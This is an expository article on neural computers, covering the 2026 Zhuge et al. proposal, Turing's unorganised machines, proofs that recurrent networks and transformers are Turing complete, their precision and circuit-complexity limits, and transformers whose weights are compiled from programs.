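# Neural computers: learned systems as general-purpose computers, and how far they can be relied on

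## What is meant by a neural computer

A neural computer is a neural network that serves as the running computer itself. On an ordinary machine, a processor carries out written instructions, memory chips hold the working data, and other software draws the screen. In a neural computer, one trained network does all of this, and the numbers it carries from one moment to the next replace variables, files and open windows.

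*Neural Computers* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta AI and KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, gives the fullest statement of the idea. It presents two early prototypes, video models that imitate a command-line terminal and a graphical desktop, and describes what a mature machine, which does not yet exist, would have to do. In *Import AI 456*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, Jack Clark called the paper mostly conceptual and compared the prototypes to the Wright brothers' work before take-off, but he thought the idea was simple enough that it might work with far more computation and data.

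### Networks and how they learn

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The units are arranged in layers that feed into further layers, and a large network has billions of weights. The weights and the connections between units together determine the function.

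Training sets the weights. It usually starts from random values, runs the network on an example and measures the error with a number called the loss, L. Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and the training program shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. This is gradient descent, and training repeats it over many examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. Training lowers the error on examples like those in the training data but doesn't directly constrain what the network does in other cases. This matters a lot for a machine that people might run for longer, or on stranger inputs, than any recording it learned from.

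A recurrent network, unlike a plain one, has memory between one input and the next. It keeps a list of numbers h, called the state, and at each step computes a new state from the old one and the latest input, always with the same weights. All the information it carries over from earlier inputs has to fit into h.

The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, instead keeps the whole text sequence available. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. Its central operation is attention. For each position, the network computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" at every position it may look back to. It converts the match scores into proportions that add up to one, then uses them to take a weighted average of the "values" stored at those positions. A strong match therefore works like a lookup, though it usually returns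 a blend of values rather than one item.

A language model writes text by producing a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. The text written so far therefore also serves as the model's working memory. The software often picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

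### What people rely on in an ordinary computer

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, Turing introduced the mathematical concept of computability in a paper of 1936–7. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. Such a machine can carry out any algorithm that a computer can run. A universal Turing machine reads the description of another machine from its own tape and imitates that machine. A system is Turing complete if, given unlimited memory and time, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

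The stored-program computer is the practical counterpart of the universal machine. It stores its instructions in memory as numbers, and its processor fetches and executes them one after another. Every step is exact, so a program that starts with the same memory contents and receives the same inputs always ends in the same state. Each memory location has an address, and a value written there stays until an instruction overwrites it.

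Users also expect programs to stay separate from data. Typing a letter into a word processor does not change the word processor. A stored-program machine keeps both in the same memory, so the processor and operating system have to enforce the separation, for example by blocking the execution of instructions from memory that holds data. When the separation fails and an attacker inserts instructions through a data field, engineers treat the failure as a security flaw.

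### The definition, and one keystroke

Zhuge and colleagues define the neural computer as a loop with two steps:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ, uₜ)

xₜ₊₁ ~ G(hₜ)

Here xₜ is the picture on the screen at step t, and uₜ is what the user does at that step. The runtime state hₜ is the list of numbers that the machine carries forward. F and G are learned functions. The sign ~ means that the machine draws the next picture from a probability distribution defined by G.

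Suppose a terminal shows an empty prompt and the user presses the L key to begin typing "ls", the command that lists the files in a folder. In a conventional computer, the keyboard sends a code, the operating system passes it to the terminal program, that program adds a character to a text buffer, and graphics routines redraw the line. In a neural computer, xₜ is the image of the empty prompt and uₜ is the keystroke. F acts as the processor, combining both with the previous state to produce the new state hₜ. This state acts as the memory and must now record that the line contains an "l". G acts as the display and draws the next frame with the letter in it.

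The example gets harder when the user finishes the command and presses Enter. A list of files should appear, but there is no disk to read it from. A file the user created ten minutes earlier exists only to the extent that hₜ still encodes it. If the state has lost the file, G can still generate a plausible list.

Two features of the formula affect reliability. G samples from a distribution, so repeating a run exactly requires fixing the random draw as well as the state and the inputs. Also, when the machine runs freely, each frame it generates becomes xₜ in the next step, so a character rendered incorrectly can affect the state.

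The definition does not depend on pictures. Zhuge and colleagues allow for other kinds of input and output, and they describe video models as a pragmatic choice that they expect a fundamentally new architecture to replace. Nor is a neural computer a new sort of chip, at least for now: the prototypes train on ordinary graphics processors. What changes is the layer at which the files, the cursor and the half-typed command live. (The terminal prototype starts from a written description and a first frame and takes no live keystrokes, so the example above illustrates the definition and not that model.)

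### The completely neural computer

Zhuge and colleagues call the mature form of a neural computer a completely neural computer, or CNC. A CNC must satisfy four conditions. They state each one formally and describe the engineering evidence that would support a claim to meet it.

| Condition | Formal statement | Engineering evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Turing complete | For every Turing machine, some initial memory state lets the network emulate that machine exactly | As memory and context grow, the same system carries longer and more structured procedures, without failing by a new shortcut each time |
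| Universally programmable | For every Turing machine, some sequence of inputs brings the network into a memory state that represents it | Users can install capabilities, call them, combine them and keep them across tasks, with no relearning and no outsourcing |
| Behaviour-consistent | For every memory state, some inputs run the machine without changing its function | One version behaves reproducibly; engineers can inspect, replay and roll back records of runs and updates; they can measure and govern drift over long runs |
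| Advantages over conventional computers | The machine realises the architectural and programming-language advantages of neural systems | Composition, routing and continuous state bring usable gains; prompts, demonstrations and constraints begin to work as programming interfaces |

Turing completeness requires only that a suitable memory state exist. Universal programmability also requires that a user be able to reach that state through the machine's inputs, without changing the weights. A network could therefore be Turing complete without being universally programmable.

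Another obstacle to Turing completeness, which the authors acknowledge, is that a network with a fixed number of units and finite precision has finitely many possible states, so it cannot emulate every Turing machine. They therefore require "unbounded effective memory", meaning infinitely many possible memory states, and point to networks that add weights or lengthen their context as they go. Ordinary computers have the same formal limit, though people can usually add storage.

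The formal version of behaviour consistency is weak. It requires only a non-empty set of inputs that leave the machine's behaviour unchanged, so one such input would be enough. The engineering version requires that ordinary use in general leave the behaviour unchanged, which is what users would care about. The fourth condition makes being better than a conventional computer in certain respects part of the definition, but the paper sets no threshold for meeting it.

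Universal programmability is also in tension with behaviour consistency. Programmability requires that inputs be able to change what the machine does, while consistency requires that they normally do not. Inputs meant to reprogram the machine and inputs meant only to use it arrive through the same channel and act on the same state. Zhuge and colleagues propose a "run/update contract", under which running the machine invokes an installed capability without silently altering persistent behaviour, and updating it changes behaviour explicitly through a programming interface. The contract needs boundaries for state (what persists from task to task), updates (what counts as reprogramming) and evidence (what people can replay, compare or roll back).

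In a conventional computer, the operating system can enforce such a contract because programs and data are stored separately. In a neural computer, saving a document and changing how documents are saved both change the same list of numbers. The authors suggest that gates could keep these two kinds of change separate. Gates, used in a 1997 recurrent network called the LSTM, are learned controls on how much of the old state survives each step. The prototypes do not test this hypothesis.

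Since nobody expects all four conditions to hold soon, the paper proposes three practical tests for now: install and reuse, execution consistency, and update governance. Its example is an incident-response routine, like those an operations team follows when an alert comes in. Once someone has installed the routine, the system should reuse it on later alerts instead of working out the procedure again each time. The same version of the system should handle the same alert in the same way, even late in a long run. If its handling changes, an explicit update should account for the change. The authors acknowledge that stable reuse, symbolic reliability and governance of the running system all remain unresolved in what they have built.

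### Where the authoritative state sits

A neural computer can resemble other AI systems that work with computers, such as assistants and simulators. Zhuge and colleagues distinguish them by where each system keeps its source of truth, the record that settles which account is correct when two disagree.

| System | Where the authoritative state sits | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional computer | Explicit programs and explicit machine state | Execute programs reliably |
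| AI agent | External environments, tools and the state of the workflow | Accomplish tasks with existing software |
| World model | A learned model of how states evolve | Predict how an environment may develop |
| Neural computer | Capabilities and runtime state inside the learned system | Sustain execution, accumulate capabilities and govern updates |

When someone renames a file on a conventional computer, the file system stores the new name. An AI agent, meaning a model that clicks, types or writes code on a user's behalf, may get the name wrong, but it can check the file system. A neural computer has no separate file system, so the learned model's own state is the only record of the name.

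A neural computer is harder to distinguish from a world model, which is a network that predicts what an environment will do next in response to actions. The two-step loop above also describes a world model, but the two differ in their standard of correctness. A world model of a desktop is judged against an actual desktop, whereas a neural computer would be the desktop, and its users could fault it only for breaking its own rules or their instructions. By this standard the existing prototypes still resemble world models, since their makers trained and scored them against recordings of real computers. In an abstract of *Neural Computers* on the site of the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues describe their aim more modestly, as training networks "to learn the dynamics of traditional computers".

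### The advantages its authors claim

Giving up a file system that never forgets needs some reason. Zhuge and colleagues offer several, and these have quite different standing.

They argue that people could program a neural computer by telling it or showing it what to do. Language models are a precedent, since a prompt in plain English already works as a sort of program, whose meaning the model learned from data rather than from a designer. Code would remain one way to install a capability, alongside prompts, demonstrations and constraints. It is well established that prompts steer language models, but the prototypes do not show that a demonstration can install a routine that stays installed, which is what the test of install and reuse is meant to check.

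The authors also claim that neural computers tolerate noise. A conventional program attaches an exact meaning to each symbol, which makes it precise and open to inspection, but brittle when the input departs from what the programmer foresaw. A network spreads meaning over many numbers and can interpolate. The authors give the example of a model trained on many spreadsheets changing as people type into the cells. It can then correctly predict the screen for a spreadsheet that wasn't in its training data, provided the same rules of interaction apply. They present this as generalization within the range of the training data, and say only that new combinations of learned operations could produce generalization beyond it. They also acknowledge that this approach trades precise local meaning for robustness, and bookkeeping and file systems need that precise meaning.

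One argument for neural computers is that they have far more data to learn from than good human-written code provides. Every session at a computer produces an input/output trace, a recording of what the user did and what the screen showed. But a trace leaves out the program's internal state, and many different programs can produce the same screens for an hour and then behave differently. The amount of data may also matter less than the argument assumes. In the proponents' own desktop experiments, the model learned more from 110 hours of purposeful use than from about 1,400 hours of random activity.

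Another proposal is to configure the machine by numerical optimisation. Today a programmer searches for the right code. Because the neural computer's memory is a list of numbers, a user could in principle define a loss, such as the error in a proof, and let an algorithm like gradient descent adjust the memory until the loss is small. This is a design idea that the paper does not demonstrate.

The authors label other parts as conjecture. They hypothesise that a capable neural computer could itself do much of what AI agents now do with outside tools, that a single numerical format for all data would simplify hardware and software tools, and that the mature machine will need "machine-native" architectures with discrete operations and computation that people can verify. One author, quoted by Clark, guesses that it will be "sparser, more addressable, and a little more circuit-like" than present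 networks. If that guess is right, neural computers would need some of the properties of the conventional computers they are supposed to replace.

### Turing's unorganised machines and the later uses of the name

The idea of making a computer by training a network is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory in London, Turing defined what he called unorganised machines and discussed how to educate them. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996) write in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* that he was probably the first person to consider building computing machines out of neuron-like elements connected largely at random.

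Turing's simplest network consists of units that are each either 0 or 1. At every tick of a central clock, each unit reads two other units, chosen at random when the machine was built, and becomes 0 if both were 1 and otherwise becomes 1. This operation is called NAND, and circuits of NAND units can compute any function of zeros and ones. To make the network trainable, Turing put a switch with one bit of memory into every connection. Depending on the bit, the connection either inverts its signal or delivers a constant 1, which in effect disconnects it. An outside teacher organises the machine by setting the bits. Turing claimed, without giving a proof, that with enough units some setting of the bits would turn such a network into a universal machine with a given storage capacity.

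As Copeland and Proudfoot point out, the claim is false for the machine he described. When both of a unit's connections invert their signals, the unit outputs 1 whenever at least one source is 1. With one connection disabled, it copies the other source, and with both disabled, it stays at 0. No combination of these operations yields "one or the other but not both". A simple fix is to put two switches in series on every connection, so that two inversions cancel and the unit performs the original NAND operation again.

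The larger gap was that Turing had no training procedure for finding the right settings, which he regarded as a central problem. He proposed to simulate both the networks and the teaching policy on a computer and check progress from time to time. Farley and Clark ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network at MIT in 1954, the year Turing died. Turing got further, on paper, with a modified Turing machine instead of a neural network. Its table of rules was incomplete, and a "pleasure" signal made tentative entries permanent while a "pain" signal erased them. He reported organising one of these machines into a universal machine after giving it an external memory.

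Several later lines of work are called neural computers or something similar, and results about one do not carry over to the others. Memory-augmented networks, such as the neural Turing machine of 2014 and the differentiable neural computer of 2016, join a trained network to a separate memory that it learns to read and write. People also describe a language model as a computer whose program is the prompt. Its weights stay fixed during use, and its working memory is the text so far. Screen emulators, including the prototypes of Zhuge and colleagues and the earlier NeuralOS, learn to generate the next image of an interface from the user's actions. The designer of a compiled network calculates its weights from a program instead of training them, so the network computes exactly what the program does, within the limits of its memory and numerical precision.

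## What mathematical proofs show about neural networks as general computers

Turing claimed in 1948, without proof, that a large enough network could become a universal machine with a given amount of storage. Later proofs deal with a more demanding case, in which the number of units is fixed but the memory a computation needs can grow without limit. Siegelmann and Sontag described a universal machine with fewer than 100,000 units in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991) and reduced this to 1,058 units in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992).

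### A Turing machine in a recurrent network

The 1992 network is recurrent. At each time step, every unit takes a weighted sum of all the units' previous values, adds any input, and changes a result below 0 to 0 or a result above 1 to 1. All weights and values are rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers).

The difficulty is fitting a tape of any length into a fixed number of units. Siegelmann and Sontag cut the tape at the head and treat the two halves as stacks. A stack gives access only to its top item. A machine can push a new item onto the stack or pop the top one off. To move the head to the right, the machine pops a symbol off the right-hand stack and pushes it onto the left-hand one.

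Each stack is then a single number. If the bits from the top down are w₁, w₂, …, wₖ, the number is

q = (2w₁ + 1)/4 + (2w₂ + 1)/4² + … + (2wₖ + 1)/4ᵏ

Written in base 4, q has the digit 1 for every 0 in the stack and the digit 3 for every 1. An empty stack is 0. The stack operations now need only multiplication by a constant, addition and clipping:

Push b: q becomes q/4 + (2b + 1)/4

Read the top bit: top = clip(4q − 2)

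Pop: q becomes 4q − (2·top + 1)

Test whether the stack holds anything: clip(4q)

Pushing the bits 1, 0 and 1 and then popping them goes as follows.

| Operation | Calculation | New q | q in base 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push 1 | 0 + 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.3 |
| Push 0 | 3/16 + 1/4 | 7/16 | 0.13 |
| Push 1 | 7/64 + 3/4 | 55/64 | 0.313 |
| Pop | top = clip(55/16 − 2) = 1, then 55/16 − 3 | 7/16 | 0.13 |
| Pop | top = clip(7/4 − 2) = 0, then 7/4 − 1 | 3/4 | 0.3 |
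| Pop | top = clip(3 − 2) = 1, then 3 − 3 | 0 | 0 |

The top bit is easy to read because the encoding never uses the digits 0 and 2. The value of q is between 1/4 and 1/2 when the top bit is 0, and at least 3/4 when it is 1, so the clipped function can rise from 0 to 1 over the gap between 1/2 and 3/4. Ordinary binary would leave no gap, since 0.0111… can get arbitrarily close to 0.1, and a stack of zeros would have the same value as an empty stack.

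The machine's table of rules is the easier part, because researchers had known since the 1940s how to build logic gates from simple units. The harder part is to make a stack pop at some ticks and stay unchanged at others, depending on a control signal c that is 0 or 1. Multiplying by c would do it, and an earlier researcher, Pollack, had conjectured that universal networks need units that multiply. Siegelmann and Sontag manage with sums:

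q becomes clip( clip(4q − 2·top + 3c − 4) + clip(q − c) )

When c is 1, the first inner term equals the result of the pop and the second is clipped to 0. When c is 0, the first term is negative, so it is clipped to 0, and the second leaves q unchanged.

The simulation is also fast. If the Turing machine takes T steps, the network takes 4T ticks plus time proportional to the input's length. Since one fixed network simulates a universal machine, it can receive a program on its input line along with the data. With exact arithmetic, 1,058 units are enough for universal programmability as well as Turing completeness.

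### How many bits fit into one number

Exact arithmetic is a large assumption, because the usual high-precision number format keeps only 53 significant bits. Each symbol on the stack takes up one base-4 digit, or two bits, so q can hold about 26 symbols. Pushing more than that rounds away the oldest ones. Two stacks therefore give a tape of about 52 cells, and a bigger number format raises this limit but doesn't remove it. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) likewise notes that anyone who tries to store a tape in single neurons will quickly run into the limits of the hardware.

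Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, ran into the limits of numerical precision with a working version. One variant of his network uses base 40 instead of base 4, which spaces the values further apart but uses up the digits faster. Each pop (removing the top item from the stack) multiplies the rounding error by 40, so a 53-bit number allows only nine reliable pops. That is enough to check whether the brackets match in a string of eight.

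These digits are the network's only unbounded memory. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that if every unit could output only 0 or 1, the network would have finitely many states and could only simulate a finite automaton, a machine with rules and states but no tape. Weights with infinitely many digits would allow the network to compute functions that no Turing machine can, because someone could write the answers into the digits beforehand. Rational weights avoid this, but the network's state needs more digits as the computation uses more memory.

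### Transformers that reconstruct the tape

A transformer can use its earlier outputs as memory, because it can attend to all of them. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) uses this to show that transformers are Turing complete. At each step, the transformer in the proof outputs a list of numbers that encodes the simulated Turing machine's current state and the symbol under its head. It works out the rest from its earlier outputs instead of storing the tape explicitly.

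One layer applies the machine's rule table. Another adds up the head's moves so far to get its position. A third finds the latest step at which the head was on the same cell and copies the symbol the machine wrote there. For example, if the machine writes a 1 on cell 5 at step 3 and next returns to that cell at step 9, the transformer attends to step 3 and retrieves the 1. If the head has never been on the cell, the network uses the original input or a blank. One encoder layer and three decoder layers are enough for any Turing machine, though the lists of numbers get longer for machines with more states and symbols.

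The proof uses hard attention, which puts all the weight on the best match, whereas attention in ordinary transformers blends values. It also needs numbers of arbitrary precision to label the positions in the sequence. Pérez and colleagues conclude that their model is not Turing complete when precision is fixed. There are then only finitely many labels, which amount to a somewhat larger alphabet, and without distinct positions the output depends only on the proportions of the symbols. Such a network must produce the same output for "ab" and "aabb", so it cannot determine whether the number of a's is even.

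Later constructions need less precision. Bates reports that Wei, Chen and Ma (2021) write positions in binary across several units, so each unit only has to hold a 0 or a 1. The number of units then grows with the logarithm of the running time, so doubling the length of the run adds only one binary digit to each position.

### The limits of a single pass

These results assume that the transformer runs many times and reads its own earlier outputs. A transformer that must answer immediately after reading its input is much weaker, and researchers usually describe its limits using circuit complexity theory.

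A circuit is a network of gates without loops, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input gets longer, though the number of gates may grow as a power of the input length. Each gate may have any number of inputs and may take a majority vote, for example by outputting 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A simple procedure must also be able to construct the circuit for each input length. Roughly, these are the problems that a large enough collection of processors could solve in a fixed number of parallel steps.

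In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass, provided that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. This is because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and processes all positions at once, which makes it practical to train on a massive scale. They argue that any other architecture with this advantage will probably have similar limits.

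The problems that seem to lie outside TC⁰ are those in which each step depends on the one before. One example is simulating an arbitrary finite automaton, which includes tasks like tracking five cups through a long series of swaps. Another is deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes these problems represent, although most complexity theorists believe it is. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) considers a more applied problem, how mastery of prerequisites spreads through a deep tree of concepts. Whether this problem lies outside TC⁰ is also unknown, but a proof that it does would immediately establish a limit on transformers.

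For a neural computer, the bound applies to each update, not to the whole run. Each update passes its runtime state to the next, so a computation can continue over many steps. But if the update function F is a fixed-depth transformer, it can do only a limited kind of work between one frame and the next. If a user runs a command that takes a processor a billion dependent steps, this kind of neural computer cannot in general show the answer in the next frame. It has to spread the work over many updates and keep every intermediate result intact between them.

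### What written-out steps add

Language models can compute in a loop by writing out intermediate steps, usually called a chain of thought, before they answer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the computational power this adds depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the input length n.

If the number of steps grows only like the logarithm of n, the gain is small at best. Such a transformer can solve only problems a Turing machine can solve with logarithmic memory, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where so few steps would help. With steps proportional to n, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, including the one for the five cups. With about n² steps, it can decide whether a path exists in a network of one-way links. If the number of steps may be any fixed power of n, transformers can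 solve exactly the problems in the class P, those a Turing machine can solve in a time that is a power of n. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for so many steps is probably impractical.

In their construction, each generated token records the state the Turing machine entered, the symbols it wrote and the directions it moved in one step. The transformer reconstructs the tape from these records, much as in the earlier proof. The technical obstacle is that attention computes averages, so the transformer gets the head's position divided by the current step number. If the head is on cell 3 at step 6 and again at step 12, the transformer gets 3/6 and then 3/12, and it has to match the two fractions as the same cell.

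The solution is to pair each fraction with the reciprocal of the step number, which gives (3/6, 1/6) and (3/12, 1/12). Both pairs point in the direction of (3, 1) and differ only in length. Transformers already contain an operation, layer normalization, that rescales a list of numbers to a standard length. This makes the two pairs identical, so attention can match them. The proof requires a slightly generalised form of layer normalization, an idealised form of attention, and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the run's length.

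Bates adapts a comparison by Li and Wang to list what several constructions need. In the table, n is the length of the input, t the number of steps the simulated machine takes, and s the amount of tape it uses. Li and Wang (2025) simulate a Post machine, which is equivalent to a Turing machine but keeps its data in a queue.

| Construction | Precision of each number | Numbers per state | Tokens within reach | Tokens per machine step |
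|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag | Grows with s | Fixed for a given machine | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Pérez and colleagues | Grows with log t | Fixed | n + t | 1 |
| Wei, Chen and Ma | Fixed | Grows with log t | n + t | 1 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Grows with log t | Fixed | n + t | 1 |
| Li and Wang | Fixed | Fixed | s | s |

Every row has at least one entry that grows with the computation. Li and Wang use a network whose total size in bits is fixed, but its context window must be as long as the tape, and it writes about s tokens for each step of the machine.

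Turing machines are also a poor guide to how many steps a program needs. A processor can fetch the contents of any memory address directly, while a Turing machine must move its head there cell by cell. A program that takes t steps on an idealised processor can therefore take about t² steps on a Turing machine, and a transformer that simulates the Turing machine has the same overhead. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that avoids this overhead by simulating the processor itself. The transformer logs the address and new value, in binary, of every change to memory. To read an address, it finds the latest entry with that address and copies the value.

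Running the program then takes about t·w² tokens, where w is the number of bits in a memory word, or t·w if the program uses no multiplication or division. No method that writes ordinary tokens can do much better, because writing one w-bit value takes a number of tokens proportional to w.

Ignoring constant factors, running a program of a million instructions with 20-bit words takes a trillion tokens if it is simulated through a Turing machine. Direct simulation takes 400 million, or 20 million without multiplication. Even that is far slower than a modern processor, which runs a million instructions in less than a millisecond.

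The efficient construction is also less uniform, because the network's width has to grow slowly with the length of the run. Li and colleagues remove that requirement in two variants. In one, the transformer uses lists of numbers instead of tokens as its intermediate steps, and in the other it includes a recurrent layer. Both resemble the neural computer's runtime state more closely than written text does, though their precision still has to grow with the logarithm of the run's length.

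### Programs supplied as input

Most of the transformer proofs build a new network for each Turing machine. This shows that the type of network is Turing complete, but a universally programmable machine has to run every program with the same weights.

Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. The prompt encodes the program, and the text that the transformer generates serves as its working memory. It therefore needs no separate memory device, but the text must be able to grow without limit. This transformer is nearly as efficient as transformers built for one task each. However, Qiu and colleagues constructed its weights for the proof, and the theorem does not apply to models trained on text. An ordinary language model might follow an encoded program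 correctly for a while and then make a mistake.

Schuurmans's work starts from an existing model instead. His first paper, in 2023, relied on an external memory, as Merrill and Sabharwal note. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) replaced that memory with a modified way of generating text. The model reads only a short window at the front of a long string. The surrounding software appends the model's output to the end of the string and moves the window forward. The whole arrangement is therefore a Lag system, an old model of computation that repeatedly reads symbols at the front of a string and writes new ones at the back according to fixed rules.

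"Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal" proves that a Lag system with 2,027 rules can simulate a universal Turing machine. It also reports a check that, with a single system prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied each of the 2,027 rules correctly when it always chose its most probable token.

The check covers computations of any length because each call to the model contains only the fixed prompt and the current window. Every call is therefore one of 2,027 cases, and the researchers tested them all. An error can occur only if the same input sometimes gives a different output, which can happen on real hardware when rounding varies between runs.

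However, the language model acts only as the table of rules here, while the surrounding software holds the string, which is all of the memory. In a neural computer, the learned state would have to hold the memory as well, and that state can take far too many values to test exhaustively in this way.

### From existence to training

A fixed network with finite precision and finite memory is not Turing complete, as Zhuge and colleagues concede and the table of constructions confirms. The proofs obtain the missing memory from extra digits, extra units or a longer context. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) states that, in general, a network becomes universal when it applies the same module in a loop and has access to unbounded memory. For a practical machine, finite memory is perhaps a less serious problem than mistakes, since a laptop also has finite memory and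 is useful because it makes no mistakes with the memory it has.

The more serious problem is that the proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal note that if a transformer cannot solve a problem with any weights, no amount of training will help, so proofs of limits apply directly to trained networks. They add that proofs of what transformers can do may not apply to trained networks, because training may produce quite different weights. Pérez and colleagues also note that Turing completeness does not ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice.

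Musat's result is more closely related to training, where practitioners usually add a penalty for large weights to the loss. Networks trained this way tend to do better on new data. Musat asks how small the weights of a looped transformer can be, at a fixed precision, if it is to compute a given function. If K is the length of the shortest program for the function, the minimum total size of the weights, suitably measured, approaches K/log₂K as K grows. The network with the smallest weights is therefore close to the shortest program, and a short program that fits the examples is a good candidate for the rule behind them.

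Musat's equivalence holds only for the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not reach. His model also keeps exact fractions in its intermediate calculations and lengthens its context at every step.

Even weights that are nearly right may not be good enough. If training had produced 4.01 instead of 4 as the multiplier in the pop operation, the stack that held 1, 0 and 1 would still return all three bits correctly, but q would end at about 0.16 instead of 0, and the test for an empty stack would return 0.65, which is neither yes nor no. A deeper stack would start returning wrong bits, because each pop multiplies the accumulated error by about four. Constructions that keep every value at 0 or 1 should tolerate small errors better, since a unit can push a value of 0.98 back to 1. How much better is an empirical question that Bates lists as open, along with whether further training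 on a narrow set of inputs would replace a correct general construction with shortcuts that work only on those inputs.

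## Networks whose weights are written by a compiler

The proofs in the last section describe suitable weights on paper. A compiler can calculate such weights and produce a network that runs. It translates a program into matrices of numbers, whereas an ordinary compiler translates it into instructions for a processor.

### A small language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced the language RASP in 2021 to describe what a transformer does in a programmer's terms. Every variable in RASP is a list with one entry per token. Elementwise operations compute each entry from entries at the same position. They correspond to a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Two operations, select and aggregate, move information between positions and together correspond to attention. Select marks which positions each position should read, and aggregate averages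 the entries found there.

Suppose a program must count the brackets still open at the end of "(()". An elementwise step turns each "(" into +1 and each ")" into −1. For each position, select marks that position and all earlier ones, and aggregate averages the values at the marked positions. At the third position the average is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 1/3. Another elementwise step multiplies this by the number of positions, 3, which gives 1, the number of open brackets.

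Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It gives each variable its own places in the list of numbers that the transformer carries for each token, so that variables don't overwrite each other. Tracr turns an elementwise operation into feed-forward weights that read some places and write to others. For a select, it chooses the query and key weights so that the match score is high exactly where the program's condition holds. Operations that depend on earlier results go into later layers. Lindner and colleagues built these networks to test interpretability methods, because how the networks work is known in advance.

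RASP has no loops, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a program can take. *ALTA*, a later language and compiler for transformers, adds loops. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) had already used a loop to build something closer to a processor. The input sequence holds both the instructions and the memory. A fixed set of layers processes the sequence, and the result goes back in as the next input. The layers emulate a program counter, which tracks the next instruction, as well as conditional branches and function calls. Changing the input sequence changes the program without changing the weights.

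### An interpreter that writes out its trace

The looped transformer can rewrite its memory, whereas a language model can only add tokens to the end of its text. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), published in March by the AI company Percepta, describes a transformer that works under this restriction. Its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set into which compilers can translate C and other languages. The user supplies the program's instructions as tokens, and the network then generates an execution trace, a step-by-step record of the program's state, one token at a time.

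WebAssembly keeps intermediate results on a stack. Each number takes four tokens, one for each byte, lowest byte first. Adding 3 and 5 gives the following trace.

| Instruction | Tokens the network writes | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Push 3 | 03 00 00 00, commit +1 | 3 |
| Push 5 | 05 00 00 00, commit +1 | 3, 5 |
| Add | 08 00 00 00, commit −1 | 8 |

The commit token ends the step and records how the height of the stack changed. No instruction takes more than five tokens.

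To carry out the addition, the network must compute the position of the next instruction and the height of the stack. Both are running totals, and it computes them as the RASP program counts brackets, by averaging all the recorded changes and multiplying by the number of steps. After two pushes the height is 2. The trace serves as a log of memory, like the one in the construction by Li and colleagues, so the network reads the stack by finding the latest values written at heights 2 and 1. These are 5 and 3, and it writes their sum.

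### How attention finds an address

A transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side in each layer. Percepta's heads use keys and queries of only two numbers each. A value stored at address i gets the key (2i, −i²), and a request for address q uses the query (q, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the score:

2iq − i² = q² − (q − i)²

The term q² is the same for every key, so the score is highest where i equals q. The example below shows a request for address 3 among five stored addresses.

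| Address i | Key | Score for the query (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| 2 | (4, −4) | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| 3 | (6, −9) | 18 − 9 = 9 |
| 4 | (8, −16) | 24 − 16 = 8 |
| 5 | (10, −25) | 30 − 25 = 5 |

The correct address scores only 1 higher than its neighbours, however large the addresses are. With ordinary attention and no extra scaling, address 3 would get only about 56% of the weight, and the result would be a blend of values from several addresses. Percepta therefore uses hard attention, as Pérez and colleagues did in their proof, and averages the values if there is a tie.

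Because the margin is small, numerical precision also matters. The usual 32-bit number format can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but only every second one just above that. Since 4,096² is 2²⁴, the scheme works for addresses 0 to 4,096. At address 4,097 the correct score would be 16,785,409, but the format rounds it to 16,785,408, which is also the score of both neighbours. A read therefore returns the average of three stored values. A 64-bit format raises the limit to about 95 million addresses.

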